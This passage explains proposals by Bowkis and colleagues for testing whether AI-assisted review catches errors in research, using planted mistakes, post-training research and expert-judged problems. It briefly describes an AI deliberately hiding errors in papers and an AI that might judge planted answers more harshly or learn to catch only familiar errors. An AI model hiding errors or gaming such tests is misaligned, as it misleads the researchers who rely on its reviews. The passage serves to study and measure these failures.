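Bowkis and colleagues suggest several sources of realistic cases. For example, one team could prompt an AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Researchers would record which errors the second team missed and which review methods caught the most. An AI asked to hide errors may produce more devious ones than it would make by accident, so this approach is useful for studying deception but may be less useful for studying honest mistakes.

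They also suggest using research finished after the AI's training data ends. A group could use this research to collect the AI's sincere mistakes by asking it questions that scientists have since settled and keeping the wrong answers. The AI would then design a test for each one. These planted answers would contain errors the AI actually makes, and the AI could not remember the right answers from its training. The group would have to block the AI's web access, and questions that scientists settled quickly may be easier than the ones the group cares about.

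Another option is to use problems that experts can judge but the team being tested can't. For example, chemists could plant false answers about crystals, and a team with no chemistry training could run the procedure with the AI's help. If the team accepts many of the false answers, the AI's help isn't enough to make up for their lack of knowledge, and it probably won't be enough when the whole field lacks the knowledge.

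The AI may also treat planted answers differently from its own. It might design a harsher test for an answer it thinks someone else wrote, so the group should present every answer in the same form to a fresh copy of the AI. Developers should also keep the planted answers out of training, or the AI could learn to write tests that catch those particular errors but remain weak at catching others.

Nobody yet has a collection of the mistakes made by a new model that is more capable than any before it. A developer can plant mistakes made by earlier models, and a procedure that misses those is inadequate. But if the procedure catches them all, the rule of three's upper limit on the miss rate applies only to the earlier models' mistakes, and the new model may make different ones.
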